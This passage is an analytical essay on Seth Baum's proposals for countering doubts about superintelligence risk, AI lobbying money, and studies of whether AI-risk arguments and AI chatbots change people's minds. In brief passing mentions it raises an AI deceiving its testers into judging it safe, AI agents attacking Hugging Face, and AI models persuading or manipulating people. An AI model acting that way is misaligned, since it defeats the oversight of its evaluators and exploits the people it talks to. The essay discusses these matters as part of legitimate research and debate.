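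Advertisements like these don't count as politicized skepticism under Baum's definition, since they express no doubt about AI risk. Correcting myths about superintelligence would not have helped Bores, who lost his primary in June. Voters would have benefited from better information about who was paying for the ads. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites The Intercept's finding that the group had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, a practice that a watchdog says broke disclosure rules.

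Advocates have wealthy backers too. A rival group, Public First Action, supports candidates who want more government oversight of AI. Scripps News reports that it has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI. The two networks together spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose Bores. Philanthropists also fund much of the research that advocates cite. For example, Open Philanthropy commissioned Carlsmith's report and paid for the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration.

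If a donor's vested interest is a reason to distrust doubts about AI risk, it is also a reason to distrust warnings about it. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that stories about superintelligence do "very intentional political work" and draw governments' energy towards speculative future systems. In 2018, Baum had already written that companies might express concern about superintelligence to look responsible and so avoid regulation.

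It isn't clear that the industry's money achieved much. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs also lost in November. Public First, which was not a neutral observer, called this a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. But candidates lose for many reasons, and these results can't show what voters think about extinction.

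### Why Baum prefers prevention

Baum thinks it is better to stop a false claim from spreading than to correct it later, because a false belief lingers in memory even after it is corrected. In one type of experiment, people read that volatile chemicals had caused a fire, then learned that there had been no such chemicals. They acknowledged this when asked, but still gave the chemicals as the cause when they retold the story.

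Baum also relied on the backfire effect, which later experiments mostly failed to find, so the case against correction is weaker than it looked in 2018. He also admits that researchers have studied prevention much less than correction, so the strategies he prefers have the least evidence behind them.

### Five ways to prevent it

Advocates can educate prominent people, such as journalists and celebrities, who might otherwise repeat an error to a large audience. Climate scientists have tried this by running short courses for television weather forecasters. An AI risk advocate might brief a reporter on which companies are trying to build AGI. Baum suggests starting with people who haven't made up their minds, since it is harder to persuade someone who has already repeated a mistake in public. The main risk is that the advocate will present a contested opinion as fact. Inviting a well-informed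 skeptic to the briefing would help.

**Damaging reputations.** When prominent people won't change their minds, Baum writes, "they can at least be punished for getting it wrong." Scholars and public intellectuals have a lot to lose if people stop taking them seriously. He cites an experiment in which Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler warned a random group of state legislators by letter that bad ratings from PolitiFact's fact-checkers could harm their reputations and chances of re-election. Those legislators then made fewer false statements. Baum proposes spreading the message that "Steven Pinker is unenlightened about AI", a play on the title of Pinker's book *Enlightenment Now*.

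The experiment gives little support to that slogan, because PolitiFact rates particular statements and the slogan is an attack on a person. Baum warns that public criticism can ruin a relationship or make the critic look hostile to free speech, and that professional contrarians may enjoy being criticized. This year Scott Alexander called Pinker's public writing on AI dishonorable, but Pinker is still a skeptic.

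Customers, investors and employees can put pressure on companies because companies care what they think. Baum draws a comparison with greenwashing, in which a polluting company exaggerates how much it does for the environment. An oil company that boasts about its solar panels misleads people about itself, but it may also be telling them that global warming is real. If customers wanted accurate information about superintelligence, AI companies might include some in their advertising. In 2018, Google's employees got the company to give up its part in Project Maven, a military AI project. The risk is that a company will learn to sound responsible and escape scrutiny of what it does.

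**Giving journalists a better debate.** Reporters like stories with two sides, which is how the tobacco industry got its doubts into the news. Baum suggests offering them a question that is still open. For climate change this might be whether to build nuclear power stations, and for superintelligence it might be how far governments should regulate it. But whether superintelligence would be dangerous is itself unsettled, unlike whether the planet is warming, so a newspaper that covered only the debate about regulation would be taking the advocate's side on the main question. It would be fairer to suggest a narrower dispute about the danger, such as whether people could switch off a misbehaving system in time.

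One way to limit misinformation is to sue the organizations that spread it. In *United States v. Philip Morris*, filed in 1999, the US government sued nine tobacco companies and two trade organizations under a law against organized crime. A court ruled in 2006 that they had conspired to deceive the public about smoking, and an appeals court upheld the ruling in 2009. Baum doubts that lawsuits would work against misinformation about superintelligence, because courts are slow and the truth about a future technology is hard to establish. The main risk is that people with honest doubts will keep quiet for fear of being sued.

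The tobacco companies, however, lost for deceiving people rather than for making a bad forecast. A similar case against an AI company would need evidence that it had told the public its model was safe while hiding test results that showed it wasn't. A law limited to that kind of deception wouldn't threaten a skeptical professor.

### Warnings and compliments

When prevention fails, Baum recommends several ways to correct false beliefs besides citing a consensus. One is inoculation, which has to start before people hear the false claim. The advocate warns them about a misleading argument and explains what is wrong with it, so they will recognize it later. For example, an advocate could warn an audience about the claim that nobody is trying to build AGI, then name companies that are.

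Baum would sometimes also explain why people make the claim. His example is Torres's suggestion that Pinker dismisses superintelligence to protect his story that science brings progress. But this is a guess about Pinker's motives, and it encourages the audience to discount what he says before hearing it.

In a preprint, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans discuss political topics with an AI model set up to change their views. Some participants first read a short warning that such models can be told to persuade people and may present information selectively. The warning reduced the change in their views by about 48%.

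The warning was simpler than inoculation because it didn't refute any particular argument. Orchinik and Rand also point out that the topics they used have reasonable arguments on both sides, so people who resisted the model weren't necessarily resisting anything false. An advocate who warns an audience about "industry talking points" might likewise lead them to resist good reasons for doubt along with bad ones. Skeptics can use this method too, as Cegłowski did with his joke-telling robot.

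Baum also suggests affirming people's self-worth, which he thinks the idea of superintelligence can threaten. Psychologists have found that people are more open to threatening information after they recall how they live up to their own values. Baum therefore recommends telling AI researchers that their work is impressive and important before explaining why superintelligence might be possible. With people worried about superintelligence, he would agree that extreme risks matter before explaining why superintelligence may not be such a large one.

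This can easily sound like flattery, and it assumes the doubt is defensive. If Togelius asked how an AI would replace the global chip supply chain and got a compliment on his research, he would reasonably conclude that the advocate had no answer.

### Keeping AI out of party politics

People judge scientific claims partly by what their political allies think, so Baum advises against tying concern about superintelligence to one party or ideology. In 2018 he was encouraged that early American bills on AI had sponsors from both parties.

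AI still doesn't divide Americans neatly by party. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes a bipartisan backlash against the super PACs. Common Dreams notes that Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, wants to restrict data center construction, while Bernie Sanders, on the left, wants to stop it altogether. Leading the Future has also spent money to help candidates from both parties.

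Advocates risk avoiding anything divisive, including their own proposals. Those who want a ban on superintelligence should say so, even if they lose some allies.

### What changes a conspiracy believer's mind

The last of Baum's methods is to explain in detail what is false, what is true and how we know. A meta-analysis found this to be the most effective way to correct students' misconceptions about science. Baum worried that it requires more attention than most of the public will give.

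A study from November 2026 suggests that this is less of a problem than he thought. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, give their reasons, and rate their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The participants then discussed it with an AI model and rated it again. Earlier research had shown that such conversations reduce belief, and Costello and colleagues wanted to know why. In their first experiment, with 1,290 people, they changed one feature of the conversation at a time:

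| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Standard version | 10.9 points |
| The AI was told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| The AI was told to keep its answers short | 13.8 |
| Participants were told it was a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants were told the AI would try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| The AI was told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version was clearly less effective than the standard one. Without facts, the AI relied more on stories and appeals to empathy, which worked less well. The other features may still matter somewhat, because the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about six or seven points or more.

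In a second experiment, with 903 people, belief fell by 14.6 points after a conversation with the AI and by 11.8 after a single message that addressed the person's own reasons. It fell by only 1.4 points when people talked to the AI about something unrelated. So an explanation can be fairly short and still work. But most people kept their belief. Of those who began above the midpoint of the scale, about 17% ended below it after the standard conversation in the first experiment and 23% in the second.

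Disbelief in AI catastrophe is not a conspiracy belief. A skeptic like Thorstad doesn't allege a secret plot, and nobody has the kind of evidence against his view that can refute a false story about the past. The study may be a useful guide to correcting plain factual errors, such as the claim that nobody is trying to build AGI, but it can't show that better explanations would make people expect a catastrophe.

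People who had already heard counterarguments to their conspiracy theory and found them unconvincing seemed to change their minds less, though the evidence for this was inconclusive. This possible effect gives advocates a reason to avoid weak arguments.

### When is a forecast misinformation?

A serious problem for Baum's approach is that nobody can fact-check a claim about 2050, so calling such a claim misinformation may be just another way of disagreeing with it.

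Although Baum is careful about which claims he calls false, he defines misinformation broadly enough to include claims that people present as true and later find to be false. He gives the example of two people who both take superintelligence seriously. Bostrom worries that an AI could trick its testers into thinking it is safe, while the AI researcher Ben Goertzel expects people to spot the problem before the AI is clever enough to hide it. Baum writes, "Only one of these views can be correct; the other would qualify as misinformation." (He then adds that the answer could differ from one AI system to another.)

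By that standard, anyone who turns out to be wrong about the future is spreading misinformation now. Calling a claim misinformation then means little more than calling it mistaken, but the word suggests remedies designed for lies. Whichever of Bostrom and Goertzel turns out to be wrong would deserve a damaged reputation for an honest guess, and nobody can yet say which one that is.

Even Baum's clearest example, Pinker's remark about AGI projects, is partly a matter of opinion. Pinker was wrong about the projects, but he also called the concept of AGI "barely coherent". Baum answers that AGI has a research journal and a professional society, but these don't show that the concept is coherent, since astrology has journals too. Togelius has given serious reasons to doubt that anyone has defined general intelligence well. A fact-checker should have corrected only what Pinker said about the projects.

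Punishing doubt would also make expert opinion weaker evidence. Suppose 60 out of 100 researchers are worried about AI and 40 aren't. If half of the 40 keep quiet because they don't want to be called deniers, outsiders will hear from 80 people, 75% of whom are worried, and will think the consensus is stronger than it is.

Advocates should also remember that they could have been punished themselves. In 2009, when members of the AAAI's panel wanted to reassure the public, anyone trying to discredit people for spreading misinformation about AI might well have started with those warning about superintelligence.

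Baum says misinformation can favor either side. He notes that some people may be motivated to believe in superintelligence, such as the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who has wanted since he was about 15 to build an AI smarter than himself and then retire. People who care deeply about extreme risks may likewise resist evidence that the risk from superintelligence is small. Baum also allows that the skeptics may be right, and that politicized skepticism could do some good if it prevented a harmful law.

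His methods therefore apply to advocates too. An advocate who says that scientists agree on a 10% chance of extinction is misreporting a survey, and a skeptic can correct them with the published results. If a company calls its model safe when its own tests show otherwise, it deserves to lose its reputation and perhaps to be held liable in court. But when a professor says that superintelligence is centuries away, an advocate who disagrees has to answer her with arguments.

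## Measuring whether the responses change minds

Since 2016, researchers and bloggers have tried to measure whether arguments about AI risk change minds, usually by asking people how worried they are before and after they read or hear one. Most of these tests are small, and several come from people who hoped the arguments would succeed. Someone can also give a more worried answer without having become more worried.

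### Advice from 2016

Yampolskiy's rules for addressing a general audience come from *A Survey on AI Risk Communication Strategies* (Garfinkel, Dafoe and Cotton-Barratt, August 2016). The survey's six practices include citing credible people, avoiding science fiction and lurid disaster scenarios, stressing that the question is technical, and not talking only in abstractions such as "optimization".

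A speaker may use science fiction if it interests the audience enough to make up for making the field seem less important and its researchers less credible. A clip from *Terminator*, for example, might hold everyone's attention but stop them from taking the speaker seriously. Abstractions can make a speaker sound credible but lose the audience's interest. Neither interesting people nor earning their respect is the same as convincing them that a catastrophe is likely.

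Yampolskiy doesn't say how many people the advice is based on or how much difference any of the six practices makes. He also writes that most ways of communicating AI risk are effective, citing an experiment on Scott Alexander's blog.

### Four essays and a control

Alexander asked readers of his blog, Slate Star Codex, to read an essay and rate their concern about AI risk from 1 to 10. He assigned each reader one of five essays by the last digit of their birth date. Four were about AI risk, including a draft of his own *Superintelligence FAQ*. The fifth, a physicist's essay on whether we live in a simulation, was the control. Alexander removed the authors' names, and only about 10% of readers were fairly sure who had written the essay they read.

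Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* reports that average concern rose by half a point from before reading to after, as it would if half the readers had moved up one point and the rest hadn't moved. The four essays together did better than the control by more than chance would explain. The half-point rise doesn't measure that gap, but the gap was less than a point, since all five groups ended with averages between 5 and 6.

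Alexander also asked about separate steps in the argument:

| How likely is it that... (1 to 10) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| people invent human-level AI before 2100? | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| it becomes superintelligent within 30 years? | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| it becomes superintelligent within one year? | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| a superintelligent AI turns hostile to humanity? | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| a hostile superintelligence defeats humans? | 6.8 | 7.1 |

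These readers mostly doubted that human-level AI would arrive this century and that it would improve very fast. They needed less persuading that a superintelligence might be hostile and would win. The group was unusual in that about 60% already knew the debate fairly well and only about 2% had never heard of it. Concern rose by 0.8 points among those who knew only a little, which wasn't clearly different from the rise among everyone else.

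None of the four essays clearly beat the others, but with roughly 725 people per essay, the experiment could easily have missed a small difference. If individual answers typically differed from the average by about 2.5 points, it would probably have missed a 0.2-point difference between two essays.

A month later Alexander surveyed his readers again and found that about two-thirds of the effect remained.

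### What a control group and dropouts can change

A simple before-and-after comparison can make a weak essay look powerful. Suppose 100 people read an essay about AI risk and another 100 read one about gardening. Everyone rates their concern about AI in a survey before reading, but only 60 people in each group answer the second survey a month later. Among those who read the AI essay, concern has risen by 0.8 points in the 60 who reply and fallen by 0.2 in the 40 who don't, because the essay annoyed them. In the gardening group, it has risen by 0.2 points among repliers and non-repliers alike, because AI has been in the news. A before-and-after comparison of the people who replied would credit the AI essay with a rise of 0.8 points, but its average effect on all 100 readers was 0.2.

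| Whose answers count | AI essay | Gardening essay | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI readers who replied | +0.8 | no control | 0.8 |
| Everyone who replied | +0.8 | +0.2 | 0.6 |
| Everyone who started | +0.4 | +0.2 | 0.2 |

The true effect is 0.2, a quarter of what a researcher with no control group would report. A researcher can't calculate the last row, because the people who dropped out never said what they thought. A cautious researcher might count them all as unchanged, which makes the rise 0.48 points for the AI essay and 0.12 for the gardening essay. The estimated effect then falls to 0.36, which is still too high but much closer to the true effect.

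In Alexander's experiment, the first survey had 3,627 respondents and the second had 2,347. One reader suggested that people who hated the subject had dropped out and that the essays might not have persuaded anyone. Alexander replied that the half-point rise happened within the first survey, before anyone could skip the second.

He was right about that, but the dropouts could still affect his estimate of how long the change lasted. If everyone who left had returned to their old opinion, about 43% of the effect would have remained after the month, not two-thirds.

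### Telling researchers what they want to hear

A demand effect is a change in survey answers caused by people saying what they think the researcher wants to hear. Alexander's experiment was prone to this. He opened his call for volunteers, Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment*, by saying he had been trying to write a persuasive essay about AI risk. The volunteers were readers of his blog, and many presumably wished him well.

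Alexander tried to deal with this by asking only half of them for their opinion beforehand, so that the other half would have no earlier number to raise. Both halves gave similar answers afterward, which suggests that remembering an earlier answer didn't matter much, but it doesn't rule out politeness. One reader pointed out that people may be more willing to endorse a claim because somebody in front of them is arguing for it, and wondered whether someone "less beloved" would get the same result.

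The control essay didn't solve the problem of polite answers either. Some readers wrote to ask what it had to do with AI risk, which Alexander took as a sign that they hadn't recognized it as a control. But they had noticed that it wasn't meant to persuade them about AI, so they had no reason to be polite about it.

A better control would make people think the researcher wants them to be more worried, but give them no good reason to be.

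### An argument about music

AI Impacts ran an informal poll of the American public to learn which arguments for AI risk people found convincing. Nathan Young and a colleague, who had been collecting these arguments, surveyed about 570 people across four rounds, 500 of them in the main round. Each person estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again.

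One of the eleven arguments was a control. AI Impacts introduced it, like the rest, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but it was only a claim that AI might contribute a lot to music production. According to AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, people rated it the third most compelling, but only two real arguments did worse at raising their estimates.

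In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. If that means about 100 people went up and 75 went down, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 6% of the time. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points for the real arguments.

In the first round, by contrast, 21 of 40 people lowered their estimates and only 7 raised them, often after calling the argument fairly compelling. AI Impacts thinks the counterarguments it listed under each argument caused this, because estimates rose overall in the second and fourth rounds, which left them out. It didn't randomly assign people to the two versions within one round, so something else may have differed, but the reversal is large.

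Advocates who leave out the counterarguments may change listeners' minds more, but the change may vanish as soon as those listeners meet a skeptic. A reader of the results suggested adding a reply to each counterargument, which would show whether the argument itself has an effect when people see both sides.

The answer format also affected the results. People changed their estimates more often, both up and down, when they used a slider, probably because it is hard to put a slider back in exactly the same place. Their initial estimates were lower when they chose from buttons. Young suggested that the buttons for "under 1%" and "1 to 5%" made low answers seem more acceptable.

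The appeal to expert opinion did worst at raising estimates, possibly because it gave 5% as an example of the risk experts see. The median starting estimate in the poll was 11%, so many people may have concluded that experts were less worried than they themselves were. An advocate who quotes a survey of researchers to a member of the public could make the same mistake.

The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human processes getting out of control, such as technology changing too fast or people acquiring tools that could cause a catastrophe. Arguments about AI as a dangerous new agent came next. But AI Impacts calls the poll "small and scrappy", and each argument had only about 45 readers, so a few different answers could change the whole ranking.

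### Five minutes of reading for experts

In a similar experiment, Field randomly gave each AI expert in his survey one of four short passages and asked for their views on AI before and after reading it. One was an excerpt from Stuart Russell on the difficulty of alignment, another was Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of the near future, and a third was a well-known warning by Bill Joy that dealt mostly with other technologies. The fourth, used as a baseline, was a WIRED article about preventing malicious use of AI, which mentioned neither AGI nor extinction.

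Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the passages had similar effects. Field suggests that experts hold robust views of the world and may be defensive about them, but his experiment was too small to show whether this is true. Only 87 of the 111 experts continued past the reading, or about 22 per passage. Comparing only the answers given afterwards, two groups of that size could easily differ by up to 0.7 points on his five-point scale by chance. Alexander's half point on a ten-point scale equals only about 0.2 points on Field's, so Field would probably have missed an effect of that size.

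The experts found Russell's passage the most convincing. One respondent complained that the reading contained "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Both reactions fit the 2016 advice to cite credible people and avoid vivid disasters. The preference for Russell is also compatible with the failure of the expert-opinion argument in the AI Impacts poll, because Russell gives his reasons, while a survey figure contains only the conclusion.

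### An evening at Harvard

Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 11 March 2026. He spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed the subject with Greg Kestin, a member of the physics department, for 35 minutes, and then took questions. Kestin raised counterarguments, including that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human writing.

About 180 people attended. Kestin and Soares matched the answers of 89 who completed surveys both before and after. Their average estimate of the risk if AI companies continue largely unimpeded rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Afterward, 29 of them chose a higher range, 6 chose a lower one and 54 didn't change.

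Kestin and Soares also report that the median rose from 50% to 70%, but the average is a better guide here. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of another. That jump makes the talk look three times as effective as the change in the average does.

| How much they already knew | People | Went up | Went down | Average change (points) |
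|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

People who said they knew little changed their views most, as one would expect if the arguments were new to them. But Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, so people shaken by the talk may have decided that they hadn't known much before. Only two people in the expert row changed their minds.

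Before the talk, newcomers and experts gave similar estimates. Afterwards, people who had known less tended to be more worried than people who had known more. This should also worry advocates a little, because the experts may have seen weaknesses that the newcomers missed. Alternatively, the newcomers may have been catching up with arguments that the experts had already taken into account.

The survey had no control group, and the speaker co-wrote the paper. The audience had just spent an hour with someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone, so some may have felt pressure to agree. The survey's anonymity reduces that pressure, as Kestin and Soares say, but can't remove it. People who changed their estimates also tended to become more confident in them, which Kestin and Soares interpret as a sign that beliefs really changed. This is weak evidence, because someone who was just going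 along with the speaker might report both changes.

Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If none of them changed their minds, the average increase across everyone surveyed drops from 6.4 points to about 4.4. If each of them became five points less worried, it drops to about 2.9.

### Frightening articles

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly studied whether describing AI as though it were a person changes readers' views of it. They gave 718 Americans explanatory articles about language models or recommendation systems, with or without phrases such as "how they think". The wording made little or no difference to people's views. This bears on the complaint that calling AI agents "rogue" misleads the public. A few such words may do little harm in one sitting, although Hou and colleagues say that years of exposure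 could have more effect.

To check that reading could change people's views at all, the researchers gave another group a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and major social harms. The 97 people whose answers they used had passed a reading test, so these participants had read much more carefully than most people read the news.

Afterwards, these readers viewed AI's effect on society less positively. The data were about 147,000 times more likely if average opinion had changed than if it hadn't. Readers also became less confident that safety testing works, but the evidence for this change was weaker, with a ratio of about 37. The result was inconclusive for the question closest to advocates' main concern, whether people might lose control of AI.

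There is good evidence that answers about AI's effect on society changed, because Hou and colleagues asked the same question both times. They asked different questions about safety testing before and after, always in the same order, so the questions themselves may explain part of the change in those answers. They also compared the Doomsday readers' later answers only with the same readers' earlier ones, even though four other groups had taken the same surveys. And since the packet covered social harms as well as catastrophe, it is unclear which changed people's minds.

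In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Noah Wilson reports much larger effects from a pilot study in which people read a three-minute article on superintelligence. He says 52% became moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56% became moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. If he asked people how much their views had changed, that alone may explain much of the difference from Alexander's half point. People asked whether an article made them more concerned may say yes to be polite, and people often misremember what they used to think.

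The results also depend on who takes part. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public*, by Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, tested messages in both countries. A reader of a summary of the paper warned against generalizing from people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, unless researchers adjust for how they differ from the public. The reader described Prolific's American users as fairly liberal and educated, and said 74% had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. Hou and colleagues also recruited through Prolific. Their sample was better than Alexander's because it wasn't drawn from one blogger's fans, but it still wasn't a cross-section of the country.

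Hoes and Gilardi's headline experiments, which had control groups and thousands of participants, also found a modest rise in concern about catastrophe.

### Votes at a debate

In a public debate on 22 June 2023, Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI research and development poses an existential threat, while Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it doesn't. Munk Debates, the organizer, polled the audience before and after. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that 67% agreed at the start that AI was an existential threat and 33% disagreed.

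Only 3 percent of the audience had changed their opinions by the end of the Munk debate on AI, according to Munk Debates (2023). According to the blog Global Nerdy, the skeptics, LeCun and Mitchell, won by gaining 4 percent. On either figure, they won the debate, but most of the audience still disagreed with them.

The 3-point change is poor evidence about which side had better arguments. A commenter on the LessWrong post says the voting system failed at the end and people had to vote by email, so some may not have bothered. If a few more of Bengio's supporters than LeCun's didn't vote, that alone could have produced the change.

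A small net change can also hide many switches in both directions. Suppose that out of 100 people, 20 switch from agreeing to disagreeing and 17 switch the other way. Agreement falls by only 3 points, even though 37 people changed their minds. The organizers would have to publish how each person voted both times for readers to distinguish this from an audience in which few people changed their minds.

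The commenter also notes that 92% of the audience said at the start that they could change their minds. People probably like to think of themselves as open-minded, and a vote on whether AI "poses an existential threat" doesn't record changes too small to switch someone's vote. Someone whose estimate of the risk fell from 30% to 10% might vote the same way both times.

### Events and arguments

Events may change more minds than essays do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration, skeptics hardly changed their views during eight weeks of argument, but said that demonstrations of dangerous capabilities would make them more concerned. Narayanan and Kapoor revised some of their views after AI agents attacked Hugging Face.

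Kestin and Soares surveyed their audience in March, and Hou and colleagues finished collecting answers in May, so both studies predate that attack. Kestin and Soares suggested that public concern might be growing as AI advances. Before the talk, 93% of their audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in 2023. But people who attend a lecture about extinction are very different from voters in general, so the comparison can't show a change over time.

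To measure the effect of the summer's events, a pollster would have to ask similar samples of the public the same question before and after July. Even then, a rise from, say, 60% to 68% could come from the attack itself, the investigations that followed, or the AI companies' own warnings. An experimenter could instead remind a random half of respondents about the attack and compare their answers with the other half's. That would isolate the reminder's effect but underestimate the attack's, because many people in the other half would already know about the attack.

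### From belief to action

Advocates usually want lasting concern that leads to action, but someone who becomes more worried today may forget about it next week, or stay worried for years and never call a legislator. Alexander followed up with his readers after a month, but the AI Impacts poll, Field's experiment, the Harvard surveys and the Doomsday test measured only immediate changes. Većkalov and colleagues' climate experiment showed that stronger belief doesn't necessarily bring more support for action.

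*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) suggests three reasons why warnings of extinction haven't produced lasting public action: people avoid thinking about death, they underestimate exponential growth, and the warnings contain nothing they can connect to their own lives.

If the lack of a personal connection is the main problem, making a danger feel closer should help. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on other topics. The researchers built an AI system that helps people write a story about their own lives after a policy failure. A story might describe waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist after cuts to science funding. Some participants wrote one of these stories, some read an expert's story on the same issue, and some used the system to write about something irrelevant, like meeting a celebrity.

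A danger can feel much closer without people wanting to do much more about it. Compared with the expert's story, the system made science funding cuts feel closer by 0.36 standard deviations and satellite attacks by 0.38. It also raised support for protecting satellites by 0.54 standard deviations more than the expert's story did, but support for science funding by only 0.16 more. Compared with irrelevant writing, its effect on support for science funding was too small to distinguish from chance.

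Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that views on satellites moved more because the subject is less polarizing. If they are right, advocates who want AI to stay out of party politics have another reason to want this, because polarization would make views on AI harder to change.

### When an AI does the persuading

Conversations with AI systems can persuade people better than essays or experts can, on at least some subjects. In *Import AI 462*, Clark summarizes experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. People rated their agreement with a British policy, then chatted by text with an AI or a human who tried to change their minds. The AI was more persuasive than elite debaters who had chosen their own issues, researched them in advance and stood to win £1,000.

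In an experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants talked to an AI or a professional fundraiser and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave nearly three times as much, about 11 pence more on average. Donations are a better measure than asking whether people care about children, because agreeing just to be polite would have cost participants money.

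The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can provide. When Hackenburg and colleagues made it write at human speed and length, its 4.1-point lead over coached debaters disappeared. Costello and colleagues similarly found that an AI was much less effective at talking people out of conspiracy theories when it couldn't use facts. Human advocates can't write as much as quickly, but they can prepare facts that address a skeptic's specific doubt.

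These results concern British policy and a children's charity, and they may not carry over to AI risk, partly because people might react differently to an AI arguing that AI is dangerous. Some might trust it more because it seems to argue against its makers' interests, while others might see its warnings as more advertising for how powerful its makers' products are. If it did persuade them, that would be some evidence for one danger advocates describe, that AI can manipulate people. An experimenter would need to separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of seeing that an AI can persuade.

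### What an advocate can expect

An advocate who sends a friend a good article can expect a small change in the friend's views, if any. Someone new to the subject will probably move more than someone who knows it well. The Harvard results and those of Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest this, although Alexander's are unclear. Winning one of these tests isn't a good reason to choose an article, because none of them could reliably separate good arguments from slightly better ones.

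People can praise an argument without being persuaded by it. In the AI Impacts poll, one person rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then lowered their estimate of the risk from 26% to zero. If a skeptic calls a point really interesting, the advocate still has to ask whether it changed the skeptic's mind.

These averages are of limited use for predicting a particular conversation. Everyone in these tests received a prepared text or talk, regardless of what they doubted. Replies to a person's own doubt may work better, but an experimenter would have to test that.

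### A better test

The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect. If answers typically vary by *s* points around the average, and the researcher wants a good chance (80%) of detecting a difference of *d* points between two groups, each group needs about

n = 16 × (s / d)²

With *s* at 2.5 points on a ten-point scale, detecting a half-point difference takes about 400 people per group. Detecting a difference of 0.2 points, which is more realistic for two decent essays, takes about 2,500 per group. Comparing eleven arguments that closely would take about 27,500 people, so it makes more sense to compare two or three.

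The participants shouldn't know in advance that the subject is AI risk, and the person who runs the test shouldn't be someone they admire. The researcher could ask each person which step of the argument they doubt, then randomly give them a reply to that doubt, a general essay on AI risk, or an equally alarming text with no real argument. Comparing the first two would show whether it helps to find out what a skeptic doubts, and the third would help reveal demand effects. Everyone should answer the same questions in the same format each time.

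A month later, the researcher should contact everyone again, report how many people in each group didn't reply, and recalculate the result with those people counted as unchanged. It would also help to offer participants a small bonus to keep or give to a group working on AI safety. The researcher should publish the main question and the method of analysis before collecting answers, so that no one can pick the most flattering result afterwards.

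A skeptic should help design the test and contribute an essay for another group to read. If that essay lowers concern by half a point and the advocate's raises it by half a point, people may just be moving toward whatever they read last. The researcher could then give both essays to a further group, in random order, and measure their concern afterward.
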